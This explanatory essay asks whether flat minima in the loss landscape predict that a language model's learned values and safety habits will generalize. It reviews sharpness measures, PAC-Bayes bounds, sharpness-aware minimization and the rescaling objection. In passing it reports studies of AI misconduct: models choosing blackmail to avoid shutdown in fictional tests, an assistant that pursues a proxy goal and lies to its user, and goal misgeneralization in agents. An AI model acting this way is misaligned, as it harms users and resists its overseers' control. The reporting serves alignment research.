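# Can loss-landscape flatness tell us whether learned values will generalize?

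## The question and the four premises behind it

The flatter a trained neural network is, the less its error on its training data grows when the numbers inside it change slightly. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat networks should do better on data they weren't trained on. Researchers have disputed the idea for years but keep returning to it. In October 2026, *Flat-RLVR* used it to motivate a new way of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

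Most of this research concerns accuracy, such as whether a network labels new photographs correctly. Developers of language models also train them to prefer some answers to others, refuse dangerous requests and pursue the goals people give them, and they want to know whether those habits will hold in situations that training never covered. A measurement on the weights alone would be very useful because nobody would have to guess in advance which situations cause trouble. Whether flatness can be that measurement is a harder question, separate from whether it predicts accuracy.

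### Weights, loss and sharpness

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large language model has billions of weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss.

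Shrink the network to a single weight and the landscape becomes a curve on paper. Suppose two networks have both reached a loss of 0.10, one at the bottom of a wide valley and the other at the bottom of a narrow one. Close to the bottom, each curve is roughly a parabola:

loss = 0.10 + ½ × curvature × (distance from the minimum)²

If the wide valley has a curvature of 2 and the narrow valley has a curvature of 200, moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.11 in the wide valley and from 0.10 to 1.10 in the narrow one. Although the two networks had the same training loss, the same small step raises it a hundred times more in the narrow valley. This rise is the sharpness, and a flat minimum is one where it is low.

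With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction of the step. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, which can differ enormously. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) sampled points around sharp minima and found that the loss rose steeply only within about 5% of the space and stayed fairly flat elsewhere.

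So anyone who wants one number has to choose how to compute it. The largest eigenvalue measures curvature in the steepest direction, while the trace adds up all the eigenvalues. A third option is to find the highest loss within some distance ε of the minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) takes the largest rise in loss within that distance and divides it by one plus the loss at the minimum. For small ε this is approximately λε² / (2(1 + L)), where λ is the largest eigenvalue and L is the loss at the minimum. With ε = 0.1, the narrow valley scores 0.91 and the wide one 0.009.

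### What it means for values to generalize

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, for whom values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. The researchers give a model scenarios in which two values, such as honesty and kindness, call for different actions, and score what it does. In this behavioural sense, a model's learned values are the preferences, goals and safety habits that its choices show, whether or not it has anything like wishes.

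There are at least three things that people might hope will generalize.

One is agreement with human preferences on new prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation. Suppose human raters prefer the warm reply and a developer trains a model on that choice. If someone later writes that they have a driving test on Monday and can't sleep, and the model answers as those raters would have preferred, the preference has generalized.

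Another is refusal of harmful requests in new contexts. A model may refuse to help a user blackmail a colleague in a chat, but resort to blackmail itself when it controls an email account and discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down. In fictional tests of this type, models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes chose blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in training, since nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. When they added tool definitions to those chats and varied the accompanying instructions, the misbehaviour dropped substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

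The last is pursuit of the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant earns the same approval whether its goal is to book restaurants or to book what Alice wants. When the pandemic arrives, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant knows she prefers this, but it still presses her to go to a restaurant and tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus.

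Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. "Book a restaurant" is an example. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization has three conditions: the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, its behaviour there does not fit that goal, and its behaviour does fit some other goal.

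Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, where it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. A similar example is a simulated mouse that learns to head for a corner of a maze instead of the cheese.

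An agent can also fail through plain incompetence, as when Shah and colleagues flipped the view of an agent in a 3D world upside down and it got stuck. The distinction between incompetence and goal misgeneralization matters for flatness because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, remedies for the first can make the second worse, because a better planner with the wrong goal gets further towards it. If flat minima help networks stay competent in new situations, they might also help a network pursue a wrong goal.

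Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. Liu and colleagues trained four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, and measured the effect on a set of 66. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values correlated at only 0.05 with the spillover from one to the other. Comparing the model's internal activations as it applied each value raised the correlation to 0.45, which is useful but far from reliable. Sharpness is one number for the whole network, so it cannot show which value will change or in which direction. At most it could indicate how well behaviour in general carries over.

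### New situations and changed weights

Generalization is about how a model behaves on new inputs with the same weights, while persistence is about what happens to a behaviour when the weights later change, for instance because a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own examples). Sharpness bears directly on persistence because it is defined by changing the weights while keeping the data fixed.

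*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual argument for linking flatness to new situations: new data shift the loss surface a little, and a flat minimum should still have a low loss afterwards. In the one-weight example, sliding both curves sideways by 0.1 without moving the weights gives losses of 0.11 and 1.10, the same as if the weights had moved instead. But this argument works only if new data slide the curve sideways. They could also raise the curve's minimum or change its shape.

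Even for persistence the guarantee is narrow, because sharpness describes the effect of small changes to the weights, and fine-tuning can make large changes in a very particular direction. This is one reason some researchers map "safety basins", the regions of weights in which a model's measured safety stays nearly constant. Persistence is also desirable only if the behaviour is good. The CoinRun agent, in a wide valley, would still run past the coin after a small change to its weights.

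A motivation can also generalize without being robust to changes in later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose ships for trade routes. They first trained it on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and pure profit favoured the same ship. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In ordinary chat, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally.

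Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two properties in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, although their "persistence" includes resistance to hostile prompts, which don't change the weights. They included a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction in an otherwise standard mix. The resulting model outperformed a comparison model with equal training compute on 44 of 53 evaluations. It was also more resistant to fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference may be partly due to reinforcement learning in general.

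### Which loss?

Developers usually instil preferences and safety habits after a model has learned to predict text, in stages with different losses. Lambert describes the main ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good answers, and the loss measures how badly it predicts each word fragment. For a reward model, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. Its loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference to a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the updates raise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference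 optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same formula but replaces r with β log(p_new/p_old), which measures how much likelier the answer has become since the start of training, with β as a fixed multiplier.

Anyone who claims that an aligned chatbot "sits at a flat minimum" therefore has to say which loss they mean. A reward model's loss measures its fit to human comparisons, while the supervised loss measures the chatbot's fit to sample answers. The reinforcement-learning objective is harder to work with because it depends on the model's own answers, which change with the weights. Leading models also go through many rounds of training, and some developers merge the weights of several specialist models at the end, so the final weights may not be at a minimum of any of these losses.

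### The four premises

The argument from "this network is flat" to "its values will hold up" needs all of the following:

- P1: A flatter minimum does better on new data of the same kind.
- P2: Sharpness can be measured so that it describes the function and not the way its weights are written.
- P3: The link between flatness and performance survives distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in training and those the model meets later.
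- P4: Low loss under such a shift means that the model learned the intended values.

P1 is the classic claim, and Keskar and colleagues already treated it as well known in 2016. Andriushchenko and colleagues separate a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization correlate closely, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well, regardless of how well sharp ones do. The argument needs only the weak hypothesis, which would be enough to justify trusting a flat network. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that regularization, a family of techniques that discourage overfitting, can improve generalization while raising sharpness. That result, mostly from image and synthetic data, is evidence against the strong hypothesis but doesn't contradict the weak one.

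Without P2, the other premises have nothing definite to refer to. Dinh and colleagues showed that, in a common type of network, multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant leaves every output unchanged but can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. A change of weights like this is called a reparametrization.

P3 matters more for values than for photographs, because a deployed model constantly receives requests unlike its training data. Researchers call results under such a shift out-of-distribution. The early signs are poor. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that in several groups of image models, the flatter ones did worse out-of-distribution. The size of the shift also matters. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to instil alignment through training documents. The effect was visible close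 to the training data, but in tests where the model acted as an agent, its scores were indistinguishable from those of a model without the extra training.

P4 has nothing to do with geometry, so no better measure of sharpness could support it. In the ship experiment, Baines and colleagues also trained a model on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, then fine-tuned it on the same kind of ambiguous examples. It chose profit in 92% of the cases where profit and the charter conflicted, while the charter-trained model had followed the charter in 90%. Nobody could tell from good performance on the ambiguous examples which motivation a model had.

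A test on shifted data helps only if the new data includes situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. If Alice moves to a new city full of unfamiliar restaurants, her assistant faces new data, but a table for two is still the best choice under both goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as one in which situations that distinguish the goals are rare in training and common in deployment. Low loss in those situations is evidence against the proxy being tested, but it does not rule out proxies that nobody has thought of.

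Anthropic encountered this problem in practice. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling the blackmail test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

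## Why flat minima were expected to generalize

There are three main arguments for P1, the claim that a flatter minimum does better on new data of the same kind. The first is based on the number of bits needed to write down a network's weights, the second on the idea that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and the third on a quantitative theorem. Their assumptions differ, and even the theorem supports only a weak version of P1.

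### Counting bits

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber began with how precisely each weight must be specified. Rough values are enough at a flat minimum, but at a sharp one a small rounding error ruins the fit, so the weights need many decimal places.

To turn this into a number, they fix a tolerable training error and find the largest box around the weights in which every network stays within that error. The wider the box is along a weight's axis, the fewer digits that weight needs. The number of bits is the sum of −log(half-width) over all the weights, plus a constant.

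In the one-weight example, suppose the weight lies between −1 and 1 and a rise of 0.01 in the loss is tolerable. The weight can then be off by 0.1 in the wide valley but only by 0.01 in the narrow one. Covering the range takes 10 boxes for the wide valley and 100 for the narrow one, so naming the right box takes about 3.3 bits for the wide valley and 6.6 for the narrow one. For a network with a million such weights, the difference is about 3.3 million bits.

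The idea that a network described in fewer bits should generalize better comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest description. At most 2^k networks have a description of exactly k bits. If k is much smaller than the number of training examples, one of these networks is very unlikely to fit all the examples without capturing a real pattern. By contrast, a network that memorizes 50,000 random yes-or-no labels needs about 50,000 bits to store them.

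Hochreiter and Schmidhuber state two assumptions behind their version. The "closeness assumption" is that every minimum of the training error lies near weights that would also suit the full data. The "flatness assumption" is that those good weights aren't at a sharp peak, so modeling the task doesn't require knowing every weight exactly. This second assumption is about the task, and if the right solution needs finely tuned weights, a search for flat minima will lead away from it.

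Their algorithm adds the bit count to the training error and minimizes the sum. In one test, networks were trained on 200 noisy examples to classify points as left or right of a line. The noise made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the new method were at most 0.25 points above it. The new method also outperformed competing methods at predicting the German stock index, by up to 63%, though one version of that task had only 24 training examples. The networks were tiny, and the tests compared training methods, not whether flatness predicts performance across networks in general.

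### A displaced test surface

Keskar and colleagues use a conceptual sketch to show the loss curve shifting sideways. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that wide and narrow minima shift by the same distance.

When training and test data come from the same source, the two loss curves differ only because each averages over a different random sample. Close to a minimum, the main effect of this difference is to tilt the curve slightly. Adding a tilt of slope g to a parabola of curvature c moves its bottom by g/c, so a weight left at the old bottom has a loss g²/(2c) above the new minimum. For equal tilts, the sharp minimum therefore has the smaller excess loss. With a tilt of 0.2, the wide valley's bottom moves by 0.1 and the excess loss is 0.01, while the narrow valley's bottom moves by only 0.001 and the excess loss is 0.0001.

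The tilt is usually larger in a narrow valley, because individual examples pull harder on the weight there. In classical statistics, if a model's probabilities are accurate, the variance of the tilt is c/n, where c is the curvature and n is the number of training examples. The larger tilt then cancels the effect of the higher curvature, so the expected excess loss is 1/(2n) per weight however flat the valley is.

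Real networks show some sign of this. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, compared the variance of each weight's gradient noise with its Fisher information, which equals the curvature when the model's probabilities are accurate. In small image classifiers, the two were almost perfectly proportional, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Trained networks are often overconfident, so the cancellation won't be exact. Even so, the displaced-surface picture supports P1 only if sharp and flat minima move by similar distances, and random sampling alone gives no reason to expect that.

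### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the test error of a network whose weights carry random noise. Before looking at the data, one chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution, the posterior, usually a cloud of noise around the trained weights. In the form that Ahmed and colleagues use, the following holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples:

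average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Both averages are over the noise, and errors range from 0 to 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Stricter versions of the theorem have an extra term that grows with log n, but it is too small to change the figures below.

Suppose the prior is Gaussian noise of width s centred on zero, the posterior is the same noise centred on the trained weights, and the squares of the weights add up to 100. The divergence is then 100/(2s²), which is 5,000 at s = 0.1 and 20,000 at s = 0.05. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is only 3, so the penalty is:

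- at s = 0.1: √(5,003 / 100,000) ≈ 0.22
- at s = 0.05: √(20,003 / 100,000) ≈ 0.45

More noise reduces the penalty but raises the training loss, and the rise is smaller at a flatter minimum. Noise of width s raises the average training loss by about ½s² times the trace of the Hessian. For example, if two networks have traces of 2 and 8, noise of 0.1 raises the flatter network's loss by 0.01, while noise of only 0.05 raises the sharper network's loss by the same amount. At these noise levels, their penalties are the 0.22 and 0.45 above. At the noise level that minimizes the sum of the loss increase and the penalty for each network, that sum is about 0.15 for the flatter network and 0.24 for the sharper one.

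The divergence is closely related to the bit count. A divergence of 5,000 corresponds to about 7,200 bits, so the theorem's penalty on test error grows with the length of a network's description. If a million weights need 3.3 bits each, the penalty for 50,000 examples is about 4.8, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy optimized the noise directly and obtained meaningful bounds for networks that read handwritten digits, but for most deep learning tasks the bounds have remained too loose to guarantee anything.

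Even a tight bound would only be an upper limit on error, so the sharp network's error could still be lower than the flat network's. The theorem therefore supports only the weak hypothesis, that flat networks generalize well.

The weights' squared norm matters as much as the noise. If the squared norm were 25 instead of 100, the penalty at s = 0.05 would fall from 0.45 to 0.22. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that sharpness alone can't ensure generalization and has to be combined with the norm. When they compared networks trained on true and random labels, the combination explained differences that sharpness alone could not. The norm also brings back the rescaling problem behind P2.

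Ahmed and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by deriving a PAC-Bayes bound from a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. They write that their bound increases with sharpness. But the formula they print has sharpness in the denominator, so a sharper minimum gets a better guarantee. The same formula appears at the end of their proof. As it stands, the result doesn't support P1.

For learned values, the theorem's biggest limitation is that it assumes test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If a reward model trains on human comparisons, the bound covers further comparisons by the same raters on the same mix of prompts, but not how a model behaves when it is given control of an email account.

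### Large basins

People often conflate P1 with the volume hypothesis, the claim that training tends to end in large basins because they take up more of the space of possible weights. P1 is about which minima generalize, while the volume hypothesis is about which minima training finds. Either could be true without the other, but together they would explain why ordinary training works so well.

Basins can differ enormously in volume. In a network with N weights, a basin twice as wide as another in every direction has 2^N times the volume. With only 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10^301.

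Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested the two claims separately. They measured a basin's size by moving from the trained weights in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the training loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1. First they trained networks on a clean dataset plus some wrongly labelled examples. These networks still fitted the clean data but generalized badly, and their basins on the clean data's loss landscape were much smaller than those that ordinary training found. Adding as little as 3% of bad examples made a noticeable difference. This fits the volume hypothesis, since the small basins would explain why ordinary training never ends up at such solutions.

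They then added correctly labelled examples instead. A network trained on 60 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset classified about 67.5% of test images correctly, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, but on the loss landscape of those images, the network trained on all 60,000 sat in a far smaller basin, so the flatter minimum generalized worse.

This is a problem for even the weak hypothesis, although the comparison is unusual because nobody who trains on 60 images will get the second network. When Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data with different batch sizes, the flatter ones did tend to be more accurate. The reversal probably happens because more data rule out more settings of the weights, so basins shrink as the dataset grows. A network can therefore be flat just because its training data constrain it very little,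 and this may be the case when a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand safety examples and finds that the result is flat.

Fan and colleagues also found a case that violates Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flatness assumption. Networks learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) can fit the training examples long before they do well on new ones. When training was extended from 500 passes through the data to 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically and the basin steadily shrank. Earlier research suggests that such networks end up with a simple method based on the cyclic structure of the problem, in which case the final solution is simple but not flat.

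### Batch size and the first experiments

Much of the modern interest in P1 comes from Keskar and colleagues' 2016 experiments on batch size, the number of examples used in each update of the weights. Small batches give noisier updates. Engineers prefer large batches because they can spread the work over many processors, but they had noticed that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data.

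Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data, each with two batch sizes, 256 examples and 10% of the training set. They repeated each run from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss they could find.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
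|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

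The large-batch networks reached sharper minima and were less accurate in all six cases. The proposed explanation was that noise in small-batch updates knocks the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones.

Accuracy consistently fell as sharpness rose, but larger increases in sharpness didn't reliably come with larger drops in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, though MNIST is easy, so accuracy had less room to fall. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Keskar and colleagues also tried several remedies for large-batch training, such as altering the training images. These narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp, which is odd if sharpness was causing the gap.

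Batch size also affects the number of updates, as well as the noise. With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data involves about 195 updates at a batch size of 256, but only 10 if each batch is a tenth of the data. Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry discussed this in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) and also noted that small-batch training moves the weights further from their starting point. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the reply to Keskar and colleagues was that the generalization gap came from the small number of updates and disappeared when researchers adjusted that number. The survey also describes training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. So the experiments showed that sharpness and poor generalization can occur together, but not whether one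 causes the other.

### Thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, then varied seven hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training) together, including batch size, learning rate and depth. They tried three values for each and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They trained all the networks to about the same training loss, because otherwise differences in that loss would have indicated which ones generalized better.

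They then tested how well more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. Each measure's score was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks it ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly. A measure based on Keskar and colleagues' worst-case sharpness scored 0.40, or about 70% of pairs ranked correctly. A version that scales each weight's perturbation to the weight's size scored 0.48, or 74%. Sharpness measures did best overall. Several older measures of complexity, including the number of weights (−0.18), had negative scores, meaning they ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly.

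A score of 0.40 is only slightly higher than the 0.36 that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a measure that used only a network's depth and was otherwise random. They therefore also calculated τ separately for groups of networks that differed in one hyperparameter. The original sharpness measure scored well when the networks differed in depth (0.82) or learning rate (0.72). It scored −0.36 for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. More dropout usually improved generalization, but the measure tended to rank the networks that generalized better as worse. The scaled version scored only 0.15.

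Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across different kinds of comparison. A measure that is right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in the tenth averages 90%, but it has failed as a theory of generalization. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten random starts for each setting. They discarded comparisons where the difference in generalization was indistinguishable from noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 for network width.

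The study made about 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. Each measure had at least one pair of settings for which it always picked the wrong network. One measure that combines flatness with PAC-Bayes did well at predicting the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely for four to five.

Judging a measure by its worst result across thousands of settings is a severe test. Some measures did well in most settings, and most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. But a severe test is appropriate if the measure will be used to vouch for a particular model, because a developer who measures the sharpness of one new chatbot can't tell whether its architecture and training resemble the settings where the measure works or the ones where it is always wrong.

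Later assessments haven't been much more favorable. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness doesn't correlate well with generalization in more modern networks.

The most encouraging recent result for P1 modifies the claim by considering sharpness together with complexity. It comes from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* Jiang and colleagues had already tested measures that combine sharpness with the weights' norm, but they used a fixed formula. Cheng and colleagues instead compared pairs of networks where one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often the flatter, less complex network generalized worse. They tried 16 combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures.

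With well-chosen combinations, the two factors together explained generalization well across a broad range of architectures, datasets and training methods. Measuring flatness with fairly large perturbations of the weights often worked much better than measuring curvature at the exact minimum, which sometimes failed. The most reliable complexity measure depended on the network's outputs rather than its weights. Some settings remained unexplained, and the method makes no prediction when one network is flatter but the other is simpler, which is exactly where a developer would want help. Still, the result fits the PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on both noise and norm, better than it fits the claim that flatness is enough.

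### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) turns P1 into a training method. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimizing the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it:

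1. Compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Take a step of length ρ in that direction, uphill.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a normal downhill step using the second gradient.

With two gradients per update instead of one, training costs roughly twice as much.

The one-weight valleys show why SAM should favour flat minima. Suppose ρ is 0.05, the learning rate (which multiplies the gradient to give the size of the step) is 0.005, and the weight starts 0.05 to the right of the bottom of the narrow valley. The slope there is 10, so ordinary gradient descent moves the weight by 0.05, to the bottom. SAM first climbs to 0.1 to the right of the bottom, where the slope is 20, so it moves the weight by 0.1 and leaves it 0.05 to the left of the bottom. The next update sends it back, and the loss stays at 0.35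 instead of reaching 0.10. In the wide valley, the uphill step changes the slope by only 0.1, and the weight settles within 0.001 of the bottom. A network that can't settle in narrow valleys will tend to end up in a wide one.

Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved generalization on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks, with the best results at the time on some of them. SAM was also about as robust to wrongly labelled training data as methods designed for it. Other researchers have since tried SAM in preference training. The gains aren't always large. In Fan and colleagues' tests on MNIST, SAM found larger basins than the standard method, but raised accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the data and from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 images.

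SAM's success doesn't prove P1, even though the method seeks flat minima and its networks generalize better. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed why in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They studied two-layer networks small enough to allow proofs and found three situations, depending on the architecture and the data. In the first, flatness provably implies generalization. In the second, some of the flattest possible networks generalize badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness fail too. In the third, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalize well.

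The last situation is the most damaging to the usual explanation, because if good and bad networks are equally flat and SAM still finds a good one, something other than flatness must be leading it there. Both kinds of failure also contradict the weak hypothesis as a general law, because they include networks that are as flat as possible and still do badly on new data. The proofs concern very small networks and don't show how often this happens in large ones.

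Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a quantity that is useful to reduce during training and one that explains which networks generalize. Penalizing large weights, for example, often improves test results, although the size of the weights doesn't reliably predict how well a finished network will do. Sharpness may be similar. A team that gets better test results with SAM has good reason to keep using it, but it still needs to test the network, however flat it is.

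## How sharpness depends on the scale of the weights

P2 requires a measure of sharpness that depends on what a network does and not on the scale of its weights. The usual measures don't meet this requirement, even for a network with two weights.

### The rescaling argument

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. The network has one training example, with an input of 1 and a desired output of 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The loss is zero whenever ab = 1, so (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (10, 0.1) are both minima. At both minima the network returns its input unchanged, so they must do equally well on new data.

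The minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differ fifty-fold in sharpness. At any minimum of the loss, the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in its other two entries, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The larger eigenvalue, which measures sharpness, is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). If b rises by 0.1 at (10, 0.1), the output doubles and the loss goes from 0 to 0.5. At (1, 1), no step of that length raises the loss by more than about 0.011. The eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the weights change but the function doesn't.

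Dinh and colleagues proved this in general for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so halving the next layer's weights undoes the change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every neuron can have its own factor. A hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs can therefore be rescaled in 1,000 independent ways. Looking at more eigenvalues doesn't solve the problem, because rescaling a deep network can make many of them large at once.

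Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region fails for a different reason, which is that the volume can be infinite. In the two-weight network, a tolerance of 0.005 allows any weights with ab between 0.9 and 1.1. This region extends along the curve without end. Its area is 0.46 between a = 1 and a = 10, another 0.46 between a = 10 and a = 100, and so on. Dinh and colleagues showed that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, so all of them are equally flat by this measure.

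Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box around the weights is finite, but its size depends on the scale of the weights. If one layer has 1,000 weights and the next has 100, doubling the first layer and halving the next makes the box 2⁹⁰⁰ times as large. This shortens the network's description by 900 bits without changing what the network computes. Adding the norm of the weights, as PAC-Bayes bounds do, doesn't help in the two-weight case either. The squared norm is also a² + b², so (10, 0.1) looks worse on both sharpness and norm.

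Dinh and colleagues couldn't construct a similar counterexample for one of the measures from Keskar and colleagues, which searches for the highest loss in a random subset of directions. But that measure fails if the programmer can choose how to store the weights. In the one-weight example, the narrow valley has a curvature of 200. If the program stores a number ten times as large as the weight and divides by ten before using it, the curvature with respect to the stored number is 2, the same as in the wide valley. Some real networks do something similar through weight normalization, which stores a list of weights as a length and a direction. The numbers that encode the direction can have any scale without affecting the output.

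In the two-weight network, training can easily arrive at a lopsided minimum like (10, 0.1), because gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² almost constant. Training that starts at (10, 0) ends very close to (10, 0.1), while training that starts with two equal positive weights ends at (1, 1). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys similar conserved quantities in larger networks. Two runs of the same recipe start at similar scales, so the effect is probably smaller between them than between runs of different recipes.

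### Adaptive sharpness

The most common remedy is to change each weight in proportion to its size. Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues define it in two forms, where L is the loss, w the weights, δ the change to them and ρ the radius:

- Average-case: the mean of L(w + δ) − L(w), where each δᵢ is random noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|.
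- Worst-case: the maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ for which the sum of (δᵢ/wᵢ)² is at most ρ².

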